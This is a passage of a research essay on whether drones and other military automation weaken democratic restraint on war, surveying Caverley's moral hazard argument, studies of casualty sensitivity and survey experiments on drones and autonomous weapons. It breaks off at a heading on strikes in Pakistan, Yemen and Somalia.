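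War also endangers soldiers, who may be the voter's own children, friends or neighbours. Using machines instead replaces that danger with a tax bill, most of which richer people pay. Political Violence at Glance's *Democracy and Militarism* describes the change as a welfare gain for the median voter.

As an invented example of how this could change a decision, suppose a small war would bring each citizen benefits worth $700, and the median income is 60% of the average. The country can fight with many soldiers or with expensive machines. Danger here means the amount each person would pay to avoid the risk to the people they care about.

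| | Average tax per person | Danger per person | Cost to the country per person | Cost to the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly soldiers | $400 | $500 | $900 | $740 |
| Mostly machines | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 | $650 |

The median voter opposes the war with soldiers, which would cost them $740 for a benefit of $700, but supports the war with machines. The machines are worse for the country as a whole, which loses $350 per person instead of $200. The median voter's support depends on income inequality. If everyone had the same income, the median voter would pay the full $1,050 and oppose the war. Caverley calls this moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks because someone else bears the cost. He concludes that a democracy may fight very expensive wars if its voters pay little for them.

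Caverley mainly studies what he calls small wars, asymmetric interventions that a state chooses to make and can fight without mobilising the whole country. He expects voters who bear little of the burden to support such wars for smaller benefits or with a lower chance of success. This may not lead to more fighting, since weak states often give in to threats, as the bargaining models also suggest. A state can also win a war that was not worthwhile. In 1920 British aircraft helped crush a rebellion in Somaliland, but the protectorate brought Britain little security and drained the Colonial Office's budget.

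His theory also predicts that democracies will fight insurgents in the wrong way. Defeating an insurgency usually requires many soldiers who can protect civilians and gain their cooperation, but voters prefer machines and firepower. During the American "surge" in Iraq, which commanders presented as a turn towards protecting the population, coalition personnel increased by 28% and the number of munitions dropped from aircraft by 746%. According to *Democratic Militarism*, troops fired the Javelin, an expensive anti-tank missile, more than 2,000 times in Afghanistan and Iraq, where there were few tanks.

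### How good is Caverley's evidence?

Caverley reports that democracies took part in fewer than 15% of new international military interventions from 1960 to 1989, 24% in the 1990s and 43% from 2000 to 2009. The number of democracies also grew over this period, so part of the increase would have occurred even if each democracy had intervened only as often as before.

Surveys support his claim that most people hardly feel these wars. In September 2011, after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In 1967, 44% said the Vietnam War had affected them personally, and more of these people mentioned inflation than casualties.

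Caverley summarised his statistical findings in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, an exchange with Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016). Across 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to support higher military spending. Poorer Americans and Israelis were more inclined to use force. Israelis who thought their household spent less than average were much less willing to give up territory for peace. These results fit a theory in which people who pay less for military power want more of it, but they could have other causes, such as education or nationalism. Israel is an unusual case because security matters so much in its politics.

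His most relevant finding for automation is that democracies whose militaries spent heavily on equipment relative to people were more likely to use or threaten force to change the international status quo. This was not true of non-democracies. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if machines remove a restraint that only democracies have. But cause and effect may run the other way, since a government that plans to fight abroad has good reason to buy aircraft and missiles.

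Critics mostly question the role of the median voter in Caverley's argument. Lake doubts that this voter pays so little for war. Income tax may fall more heavily on the rich, but sales and payroll taxes do not, and rich people influence policy through campaign donations and the media. Studies of other kinds of government spending have also found little support for the economic theory behind the argument. In the example above, a median voter who paid a full share of the tax would oppose the war however few soldiers died.

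The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which voters push leaders towards war, from a weak one, in which voters with nothing at stake let leaders do as they like. She finds the weak version more plausible, because most people pay little attention to foreign policy and take their views from politicians. Her example is Vietnam, where President Kennedy preferred a strategy of deep involvement in local affairs and President Johnson relied on firepower, although they answered to much the same public. Caverley replies that the appointments, spending and military doctrine under both presidents followed the pattern he predicts.

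Caverley acknowledges that if machines only free leaders from public pressure, governments should vary more in how readily they go to war, but there would not necessarily be more wars. A cautious president would remain cautious, while an aggressive one would face less resistance. This is still enough to justify the worry about drones and weak states, which depends only on some leaders using that freedom.

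Another objection comes from the political scientist Jason Lyall, who finds that democracy has little independent effect on the outcome of wars against insurgents after controlling for other factors. These include whether the state was fighting a war of choice abroad and how mechanised its army was. Caverley answers that democracies are more likely to choose such wars and to fight them with machines, so controlling for these factors may hide part of democracy's effect.

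Caverley argues that voters accept expensive weapons because richer people pay for them. If a $35,000 drone replaces both soldiers and costly missiles, taxes fall along with the danger, and even an economically equal society could find a small war attractive.

### Conscription and borrowing

Most citizens of rich democracies stopped fighting their countries' wars before drones arrived. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and has since relied on volunteers. Kant disliked paid armies, which he said treated men as "mere machines and tools" of the state. He preferred citizens who trained voluntarily to defend their country.

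Conscription seems to make people more cautious about war. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved a draft, and they traced the effect to self-interest. A draft can also spread anxiety widely. In a Harris poll from March 1968, during the Vietnam War, only 9% of Americans knew someone who had died in the war, but 37% expressed concern about a son or husband being drafted.

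A government can also use conscripts without putting most of the public in much danger. France had 450,000 troops in Algeria by 1957, many of them conscripts, but it exempted much of the middle class. Algerian recruits made up 90% of the units that controlled the countryside, and a largely professional force did much of the hardest fighting. In September 1957, 51% of French people named Algeria as the country's most important problem, but only 9% named it as their own family's. Spending on the war had risen about eightfold in two years. Half a century before armed drones became common, the French government had shifted risk to local people and professional soldiers, and spent more money to avoid some of the political damage.

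A government can postpone the financial cost of a war by borrowing. Kant wanted to ban borrowing for war because credit let rulers raise more money than any treasury held and delay the taxes needed to repay it. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people supported a war less when new taxes paid for it than when the government borrowed the money. The United States cut taxes in 2003 while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it borrowed heavily to pay for both wars.

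Borrowing weakens Caverley's argument about inequality, since voters don't need richer people to pay for a war if nobody has to pay yet. It also leaves less restraint for drones to remove. Switching to machines would remove a great deal of restraint in a country with a draft and a war tax, but in a country that borrows and sends volunteers, the main restraint left is voters' concern for soldiers they mostly don't know.

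### Does automation matter less for rich autocracies?

An autocrat who answers to a small group has less to gain politically than an elected leader from replacing soldiers with machines because, like Kant's monarch, he can already send other people to fight. The theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies the same, since his supporters receive private rewards whether or not the war serves the public. He is also less likely to lose office after a defeat. Caverley's finding that equipment-heavy militaries are associated with aggression in democracies but not elsewhere fits this prediction.

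Lake expects autocracies to remain more aggressive than democracies even if Caverley is right about voters. He thinks autocracies suffer from a worse form of moral hazard, in which a rich ruling group taxes the poor or forces them into the army and keeps much of what it wins. Automation may therefore change a powerful dictator's military abilities more than his willingness to fight a weak neighbour.

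A rich autocracy with a small population may have money for weapons but few citizens to send abroad, and it may not trust a large army at home. Machines could let such a government intervene in places it could not previously reach with its own forces. They would make up for a shortage of reliable soldiers, an obstacle that has little to do with public opinion.

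## How strongly do casualties reduce support for war?

Voters' concern for their country's soldiers can restrain a government in two ways. Support for a war may fall as soldiers die, which can push the government to withdraw or fight differently. Leaders may also expect that loss of support and decide not to go to war at all. Most research measures the first effect, because pollsters ask about ongoing wars and rarely about wars a government decided against.

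### The first hundred casualties and the ten-thousandth

In *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971), the political scientist John Mueller compared poll answers about the two wars with the total number of Americans killed, wounded or missing at the time of each poll. He found that support started high in both wars and fell with the logarithm of total casualties, so each tenfold increase in casualties reduced support by about the same amount. His 1973 book, quoted in Miller (2007), *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, puts that amount at about 15 percentage points.

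One of Mueller's equations for Korea is

support (%) = 117.44 − 15.51 × log₁₀(casualties)

| Casualties so far | Predicted support | Points lost with the next 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 0.007 |

The hundredth casualty reduces support for a war a hundred times as much as the ten-thousandth. An increase from 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers dead, wounded or missing reduces support by the same amount as an increase from 100 to 200.

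Mueller's equation implies that machines that cut casualties by 90% would always leave support for a war about 15 points higher, whether they cut them from 100,000 to 10,000 or from 1,000 to 100. The equation can't hold at every scale, since it predicts 102% support after ten casualties. Mueller fitted it to two large ground wars, so it gives little guidance about a raid in which a state might lose five soldiers or none, which is the kind of operation that drones often replace.

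### Recent and local losses

In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Gartner and Segura (1998) raise three objections to using cumulative casualties to explain support for war. A running total never falls, so it will match any opinion that declines over time, whatever caused the decline. It also hides differences between wars, such as American losses peaking early in Korea but growing until 1969 in Vietnam. Finally, it understates the effect of turning points. Using Mueller's own polling data, they found that recent casualties also help to explain opinion when losses are accelerating.

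*The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner 2008) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 people, three about Iraq and three about invented interventions. Both high recent casualties and a rising trend reduced approval. But in a 2021 experiment, Tanisha Fazal found that casualty numbers made no difference to opinion about a hypothetical deployment to Syria.

Mueller's running total also fits polls from the Iraq war. *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* (2012) used more than 400 polls from the first six years and found that total casualties explained the decline in support better than recent ones. If voters react to the total, a government that replaces soldiers with machines in the middle of a war only slows the decline, whereas it can recover support if they react mainly to recent losses.

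Casualties seem to reduce support for war most in the places the soldiers came from. Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, sorted losses in Korea and Vietnam by soldiers' hometowns and by date, and found a strong link with public support. David Karol and Edward Miguel found that higher casualty rates in Iraq were associated with lower support for George W. Bush in the 2004 election, which he won. Musgrave reviews such studies in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* and concludes that deaths did affect how voters judged the president and members of Congress, mostly through local news and local elections. He adds that it is very hard to show that a war caused an election result.

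### Deaths or defeat?

Voters might turn against a war because soldiers are dying or because their side is losing, and the two often happen together. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) tried to separate these two causes in *Fighting to win*. They filled some of the gaps in the polling on Korea and Vietnam with answers to similar questions, used a statistical method that can handle the remaining gaps, and controlled for the major shocks of each war.

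In Korea, the shock was China's entry in late 1950. A model based on casualties alone predicts that support fell from 52% in September to 47% in December, but it actually fell from 63% to 39%. After controlling for China's entry, Sidman and Norpoth found no effect of casualties on support. In Vietnam, support was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, despite years of heavy fighting. Support collapsed after the Tet Offensive, the surprise communist attacks of early 1968, which they estimate eventually lowered it by 14 points. Controlling for Tet shrank the estimated drop in support from a tenfold increase in deaths from about 10 points to fewer than 4.

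These results do not fully refute Mueller's figure. The Korean estimate rests on 27 observations and is too imprecise to rule out a 15-point fall in support per tenfold increase in casualties. China's entry and Tet also killed many Americans, so controlling for those events may remove some of the effect of the deaths. The Vietnam estimate is more precise and suggests that Mueller's figure was too high.

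Expectations of success made a large difference to support. In a February 1968 poll, about seven in ten Americans who thought their side was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, against two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler reached a similar conclusion about Iraq in *Success Matters* (2005), arguing that Americans tolerate military deaths when they think a war is right and, above all, when they think it will succeed. The Second World War fits this argument, since it killed far more Americans than Korea or Vietnam, yet Franklin Roosevelt's popularity stayed at about 70% or higher throughout.

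*Success Matters* divides the Iraq war into three phases and measures the effect of casualties in each. A critic in *Casualties and Polls* calls this division artificial. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman raised a more basic objection, that people may call a war successful because they already support it. The seven in ten who saw progress in Vietnam, for example, may have seen it because they already supported that war.

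Stronger evidence about cause and effect comes from Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front?* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops there, taken between 2007 and 2011. Respondents said whether the troops should stay until the situation was stable or leave as soon as possible. Pollsters had not timed the interviews around the fighting, so some people happened to answer just after a soldier from their country had died and others did not. The study compares respondents in the same country and year to avoid mistaking longer-term changes in opinion for the effect of casualties.

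Each additional soldier killed by the enemy in the previous week raised support for withdrawal, which averaged about 54%, by 0.8 percentage points. Deaths of allied soldiers had between a quarter and a third of that effect, and fatal accidents had no effect. The effect was largest in the first week. It was weaker after the United States announced its troop surge in Afghanistan in December 2009, perhaps because people had grown used to the losses. The method cannot show how hundreds of deaths over several years affect support.

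Only combat deaths changed public opinion, not accidental ones, which suggests that voters see combat deaths partly as evidence of how the war is going. However, newspaper coverage also barely increased after accidents, so many people may never have heard of them. Publicity clearly mattered, because combat deaths no longer increased support for withdrawal when a major sports match displaced news about Afghanistan. A failing drone campaign produces few combat deaths for newspapers to report, which could protect a leader even if voters care more about defeat than about deaths.

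### Do voters follow events or their party?

Berinsky doubts that most people weigh the costs and benefits of a war. In his account, they look to politicians they trust, and opinion splits when the parties do. He found that American support for wars responded to attacks such as Pearl Harbor but otherwise followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict" (MIT, *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*). His work on Iraq supports this. Americans' estimates of the U.S. death toll varied widely, and knowing the right number had almost nothing to do with their opinion of the war.

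Gelpi answered with an experiment, reported in *Performing on Cue?* (2010). He gave people a newspaper story about Iraq and varied two pieces of information in it to compare the influence of events with that of opinions. People changed their attitudes mainly in response to events that contradicted what they had expected, such as news of success for an opponent of the war or news of failure for a supporter. Surprising opinions had less effect. Paolino (2017), in *Surprising Events and Surprising Opinions*, calls the experiment well designed but disputes the analysis behind this conclusion.

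Korea is a difficult case for Berinsky's argument that people take their views on war from party leaders. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war to win it. Sidman and Norpoth report that Democrats sided with MacArthur against their own president by five to four. People who followed politics closely were no more divided by party than others, although they would have heard more from party leaders.

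The two explanations also overlap, because politicians react to casualties too. PoliSciData's *Casualties Near Home Spark Congressional Anti-War Shifts Despite Wider Partisan Divides* summarises a study of more than 7,500 speeches about Iraq in the House of Representatives. The parties took different positions on the war, but members of both criticised it more after deaths in their districts. So even voters who only follow their leaders will hear more criticism when soldiers die. Those leaders have less reason to criticise a war without casualties.

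### Do enemy civilians count?

Researchers disagree about how much voters care when their own forces kill foreign civilians. Walsh and Schulzke note that some studies found these deaths hardly mattered to Americans, while more recent work suggests that many people give them considerable weight. Sidman and Norpoth report that one study found Iraqi civilian deaths reduced British support for Tony Blair.

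Civilian deaths can also reduce support indirectly. When American forces accidentally killed civilians in Iraq, militant violence increased in the areas where the government was weakest. In Afghanistan, villages that the coalition had harmed became less supportive of it. Both effects make a war harder to win and more dangerous for soldiers on the ground, so even voters indifferent to foreign civilians may end up opposing it. If the intervening state has no soldiers there, militants have fewer of its people to attack in return, and much of this indirect effect disappears, leaving whatever voters feel about the civilians themselves.

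### Leaders who expect a backlash

Leaders act on what they believe about voters, whether or not they are right. Even if Sidman and Norpoth are correct that casualties did little to turn Americans against the Vietnam War, a president who believed Mueller's argument that casualties erode support would still hesitate to send troops. Using machines instead would remove that hesitation, although voters' reactions had never justified it.

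*Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2020) reports an experiment that presented members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varied what they were told about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when they believed the public was in favour, and they expected serious political damage if they defied it. This is direct evidence that leaders consider public opinion before a war, but the experiment did not test whether they hold back because they expect soldiers to die.

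American decisions in the 1990s suggest that casualties sometimes reduce support for war. In the spring of 1994, a few months after the American deaths in Mogadishu, the Clinton administration stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide, a decision many people attribute partly to those deaths. But in September 1994 Clinton sent about 20,000 troops to Haiti, although most Americans opposed it. *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?* (Hurley 2026) describes how George H. W. Bush prepared Americans for a possibly difficult fight before the Gulf War of 1991. He expected casualties and went ahead after months of building support.

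A war with heavy casualties can also make the public wary of the next one. Mueller argued in 2005 that Americans had become strongly averse to such wars after Korea and Vietnam, and he expected an "Iraq syndrome" to follow. This wariness applies before a war starts. It was strongest against sending ground troops, so a president could avoid much of it by using aircraft.

Leaders who fear casualties have often chosen a safer way of fighting rather than avoiding war. In *Bear Any Burden?* (2010), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that highly democratic states lost fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005. They attribute this to policies that democratic leaders adopt because voters are sensitive to losses, such as building strong forces, fighting alongside powerful partners and keeping the fighting away from home. This is good evidence that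 democratic leaders think about casualties in advance, but weaker evidence that casualties keep them out of wars, because the data include only wars that happened.

Studies of how support erodes during a war have the same gap. If leaders avoid the interventions that voters would tolerate least, the wars researchers can observe are ones in which voters were unusually patient, and the polls understate how sensitive voters are to casualties. Some of the interventions that casualty aversion prevented would become possible once machines could do the fighting, but nobody can count them. Researchers can at least use survey experiments to ask people how they would respond to the same mission with and without soldiers at risk.

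### Has polarisation weakened the effect?

American voters have become more loyal to their parties since Mueller's time, which could weaken the effect of casualties on support for war. The president's supporters may stick with a war however many casualties it causes, and opponents may reject it from the first day, leaving little support to lose. Mueller found a large group, presumably smaller now, that tended to follow the president on war policy, whoever held the office. This group gave presidents considerable freedom in the short run.

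Hurley argues that a rally effect, the short-lived rise in support when a war begins, depends on leaders of both parties backing the president. She thinks the 2026 war on Iran produced no significant rally because it lacked that backing. Opinion about the war also changed little with events on the battlefield, as one would expect if partisans had already made up their minds. But few Americans died in the war, so it is weak evidence of how casualties affect support.

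Polarization's effect on how presidents expect the public to react to casualties is harder to predict. A president who has already lost the other party's voters has less to fear from their anger over soldiers' deaths, but he also can't count on a rally in public support during the first weeks. And when elections are close, his party can lose control of Congress if its support falls by even two or three points among independents or in a few districts with many casualties.

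## Do people support force more readily when machines do the fighting?

Polls taken during a war cannot show how people would have judged it if their country had fought with different weapons, but survey experiments get closer. Researchers write several versions of a news story that differ in one detail and give each version to a randomly chosen group. Because the groups are alike on average, any difference in their answers should come from that detail.

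### Drones, bombers and paratroopers

Walsh and Schulzke wrote a story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen that the United States planned to attack. Some people read that drones would fire missiles without putting American personnel at risk. Others read that crewed aircraft would bomb militants who probably couldn't shoot them down, or that paratroopers would storm the bases. Everyone rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

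Support was high for all three plans, about the same for the air strike as for the drone strike and somewhat lower for the paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of a more supportive answer were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones, after controlling for age, party and other traits. If 40% of the people who read about drones had chosen the most supportive answer, about 32% of those who read about paratroopers would have done so, a gap of 8 percentage points.

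The people who read about drones expected fewer American casualties, but they did not think the attack was more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. So the safety of American personnel seems to explain the extra support. The expectation of fewer casualties is less surprising because the drone story included a statement that nobody would be at risk, but Walsh and Schulzke found a similar pattern in another experiment that did not mention the risk to soldiers.

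The similar support for drones and crewed aircraft matters more for interventions in weak states, because bombers could already attack them. Militants rarely shoot down American pilots, and people seem to regard all air strikes as fairly safe. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the political advantage comes from the enemy's weakness rather than from the drone. Pilots would face more danger against a state with good air defences, but current drones are also easier to shoot down there. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, warned that ordinary polls that ask only about drone strikes may just measure what people think of air strikes in general.

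### The aim of the attack

Walsh and Schulzke then varied the reason for the attack as well as the weapon, which made twelve stories set in Yemen, each read by roughly 300 people. The United States would kill al-Qaeda leaders plotting attacks on Americans, destroy missiles threatening oil tankers, help a friendly government against rebels, or attack the bases of an army committing atrocities against minorities.

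The table shows how much lower the odds of a more supportive answer were when crewed aircraft or ground troops replaced drones. The percentages are derived from the published regression results.

| Aim of the attack | Crewed aircraft instead of drones | Ground troops instead of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Kill al-Qaeda leaders | 21% lower (could be chance) | 37% lower |
| Stop atrocities | no difference | 50% lower |
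| Protect oil tankers | 43% lower | 54% lower |
| Help a friendly government | 27% lower | 54% lower |

People were 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to approve of an attack that used troops instead of drones for every aim except killing al-Qaeda leaders, where the drop was about half as large. This fits the prediction from bargaining theory that reducing the risks of using force matters most when the interest at stake is minor. But the margins of error are wide, so the smaller drop may be due to chance.

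The aim of an intervention affected support more than the choice of weapon did. Respondents were more willing to send ground troops against al-Qaeda than to send drones for any other purpose. A president could therefore gain more support by presenting an intervention as counterterrorism than by replacing soldiers with drones. Depending on the aim, about 20% to 40% of respondents opposed even the drone attacks.

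Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu had argued that drones might do some good by making humanitarian intervention easier, because governments are reluctant to lose soldiers to rescue foreigners. The results partly support this. People were much more willing to stop atrocities with drones than with troops, but using force for this purpose was unpopular either way.

### Does precision make people less forgiving?

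Drones are meant to be precise as well as safe for their crews. In the summer of 2013, Walsh and Schulzke tested how this expected precision changes reactions to civilian deaths. Their story described a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. In one version, drones would carry out the attack, and 3% of the people killed in similar strikes the year before had been civilians. In others, aircraft would drop bombs from high altitude, and the civilian share was 35% or 50%.

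Before the attack, precision made the plan more popular. Average approval was about 0.8 points higher on a four-point scale for the drone strike than for the least precise bombing. All participants then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. Satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among people who had read about the drone strike, but hardly changed among those who had read about the bombing. The drone group also wanted to pay the victims' families slightly more, about $30,000 on average compared with about $27,500 in the bombing group.

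Walsh and Schulzke attribute the fall in satisfaction to people's habit of comparing what happened with what might have happened. In a study of Olympic athletes, silver medallists were less happy than bronze medallists because they compared their result with gold, while bronze medallists compared theirs with winning nothing. Similarly, a civilian death seems avoidable after a promise of precision. Removing the pilot made little difference, since satisfaction fell by almost as much, 0.59 points, when crewed aircraft fired equally precise missiles.

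The risk of losing public approval over civilian deaths is not a strong restraint on intervention. Using machines gives the government extra approval before the attack, when it decides whether to go ahead. It loses some of that approval only if civilians die and people at home hear about it, and reporters may take weeks to reach a remote village, if they go at all.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke described only drone strikes, this time on insurgents in Yemen. Support fell when the military could not be sure that all the victims would be fighters, even if the insurgents had targeted the United States. This uncertainty reduced support more than learning that the insurgents threatened only Yemen. Support also fell when participants were told that the strikes would violate international law, but being told that they *might* violate it had no consistent effect. Governments rarely admit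 that their strikes are illegal, so voters usually hear that they might be.

More recent work also finds that Americans care about foreign civilians. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026), with David Allison and Lauren Sukin, asked Americans to judge strikes that varied at random in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected civilian deaths influenced their judgments most. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred strikes that would kill fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed.

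People may be more forgiving of drone strikes that are subject to outside supervision. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 experiment that varied whether a country used drones to support its forces in a declared war zone or to kill enemies elsewhere, and whether it set its own limits on strikes or accepted multilateral ones. Respondents saw strikes as more legitimate under multilateral limits. When a country accepted those limits and used drones on the battlefield, respondents could even clear it of moral blame for civilian deaths. In Pakistan and Yemen, however, the United States set its own limits and struck outside declared war zones.

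### Are drones a moral hazard?

John Kaag and Sarah Kreps give the best-known warning about drones and public opinion. They argue that a country with drones shifts the burden of war onto people abroad and so takes more risks with their lives. They see this as a moral hazard, like the one Caverley found in voters who leave richer taxpayers to pay for a war.

In Kaag and Kreps's account, a government that wanted to kill an enemy abroad used to risk its soldiers' lives, public anger if the enemy killed or captured them, and retaliation even if the operation succeeded. Drones remove most of these risks. Because killing is then easy, officials may start to believe that it works, which Kaag and Kreps think happened in the American targeted killing programme. Voters may make the same mistake and accept wars that are unnecessary or unlikely to succeed, because they would lose so little if the wars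 failed.

If this is right, we should expect people to care less about alternatives to force when drones are available. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about an American plan to use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. Half the respondents read that the defence secretary had found the decision easy, because alternatives such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi troops were unlikely to work. The other half read that the decision had been difficult, because these alternatives were likely to work.

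Respondents were less likely to support an attack when there were good alternatives to it. Good alternatives lowered the odds of a more supportive answer by 49% for drones, 37% for aircraft and 55% for ground troops. In all three cases, approval of the attack fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Respondents still considered other options when the attack used drones, and Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics have overstated the moral hazard, at least among the public.

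They provide good evidence against the strong claim that people stop asking whether a strike is necessary once nobody on their own side can die. It shows less about peaceful options, because both alternatives in the story involved helping Iraqis fight and the story did not mention negotiation. Some respondents may have rejected the American strike because they preferred Iraqi soldiers to take the risk, which is a form of risk transfer.

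The experiment also leaves room for a weaker kind of moral hazard, in which people might prefer a good alternative to any attack but still accept more attacks with drones than with soldiers. Kaag and Kreps were worried about officials as well as voters. A defence secretary who knows that an alternative would probably work can choose not to tell the public. Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues, whose design Walsh and Schulzke adapted, found in earlier experiments that respondents who hear nothing about alternatives tend to assume there are none. Hoffman's group argues that surveys that leave out alternatives overstate support for force, a criticism that also applies to the Yemen stories.

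For the dissertation *Prone to Drone*, Shelby (2017) ran several experiments that varied the amount and type of risk. Participants thought drones were less risky than ground forces and were therefore more willing to support military force. Shelby concludes that drones make it easier to enter a conflict. The disagreement with Walsh and Schulzke is partly about emphasis, because they also found more support for drones than for ground troops but considered the difference too small to decide whether a country goes to war.

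### When the weather chooses the weapon

In all these comparisons between drones and troops, people who read about drones may imagine a different conflict from people who read about troops. Someone who reads that the United States will send drones may guess that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, while someone who reads about paratroopers may expect a longer war. If so, the drones may not explain the difference in their answers.

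If researchers tell one group that a doctor has given a patient pills and another that the doctor has operated, the second group will probably think the patient is sicker. If that group worries more, that doesn't show that they are afraid of surgery. Researchers can isolate the effect of one detail only if the stories leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else, a condition called information equivalence.

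McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, re-examined a result from the book Walsh wrote with Schulzke. In three new experiments, they told respondents that weather conditions, not strategy, had determined whether the United States would send drones or ground troops, so respondents could not infer from the choice how strong the enemy was or how much was at stake. Support for drones and for troops no longer differed.

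This weakens the most consistent finding in the earlier experiments, that people prefer drones to soldiers. But drones may still give leaders a political advantage. Outside an experiment, voters also guess from the choice of weapon what kind of war it will be. If they take drones as a sign of a limited operation, a president who sends drones benefits from that belief even if it is wrong.

The weather story may also lead readers to guess that the government expects few soldiers to die, since it would send them if the weather were different. Readers may therefore have worried less about the troops than they would in a real crisis. The effect of protecting soldiers may then be greater than zero, though still no larger than the modest gap in the original experiments.

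Neither design can show whether a leader who has drones orders strikes that would otherwise not happen, because respondents start with an existing plan of attack. If a government without drones would never have proposed a strike on that target, the real alternative was no attack, so equal support for drones and troops tells us little. Leaders can also order strikes without asking or telling the public, so opinion may have little influence on the smallest operations.

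### A strike during a recession

Some political scientists suspect that leaders use force abroad to distract from trouble at home. In the summer of 2020, researchers asked 1,198 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the performance of a future president described in a story, using a six-point scale. Average approval was 1.36 points lower when the story described a weak economy with high unemployment than when it described a strong one. Another group read about the weak economy and also read that American drone strikes in Pakistan had killed high-profile terrorists. Their approval was 0.61 points higher than that of people who read only about the weak economy, so the strikes made up almost half of the loss. News that the president had sent 5,000 more troops to Afghanistan made hardly any difference.

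The comparison favors drones because the drone story reported a success, while the troop story reported only a deployment, to a war that many Americans were tired of. The researchers acknowledge that these differences limit what they can conclude. A raid by soldiers that killed the same terrorists might have been just as popular. The experiment suggests that a successful strike can help an unpopular president, which is a motive for ordering one. But it measured approval immediately after people read the news, and such gains often fade quickly.

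### Russians and robots

Nearly all of these experiments involved Americans, but RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, studied Russians. In a hypothetical scenario, robots had no significant effect on their support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the greatest influence. Russians may not feel free to tell a pollster that they oppose a war, though, and if most give the safe answer, a real effect would be hard to detect.

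The dissertation also contains a mathematical model of a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by raising the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors a slightly stronger reason to attack. If both parts of the dissertation are right, autonomous weapons could make a government more willing to intervene without changing its citizens' views.

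### Weapons that choose their own targets

People are more wary of autonomous weapons than of drones with remote pilots. In an early YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in openDemocracy's *how scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40% strongly. But opinion depends on what people think the weapons are for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than existing weapons. Support rose to 61% when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, the 20-point difference can't be attributed to soldiers' safety alone.

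In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal decisions to machines that kill without a person's approval. Support was lower for more independent machines and for uses that involved killing. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in all nine countries.

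Opposition in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions explained little about people's views of the other uses. People who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive, followed by people who generally favoured military force. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, found similar links. It also found that people who saw other countries as competitors were more likely to support autonomous weapons. To Jungherr and colleagues' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

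Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China on what affects support for these weapons. Support was highest in China, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Many of the American drone experiments used terrorists as targets, which may have produced unusually high support, but for autonomous weapons, at least, the choice of enemy does not seem to matter much.

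Respondents in these studies judged a type of weapon more than a decision to go to war. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may still support an intervention that uses other machines. To avoid the controversy, a government could have a person approve each strike, which the public finds more acceptable, without moving its own soldiers closer to the fighting.

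## Have drones made governments use force more often?

Survey experiments measure how people judge attacks that are already planned, not how governments decide whether to plan them. Drones could affect those decisions even if voters hardly cared which weapon was used. The longest record of such decisions comes from the American campaigns against militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

### Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

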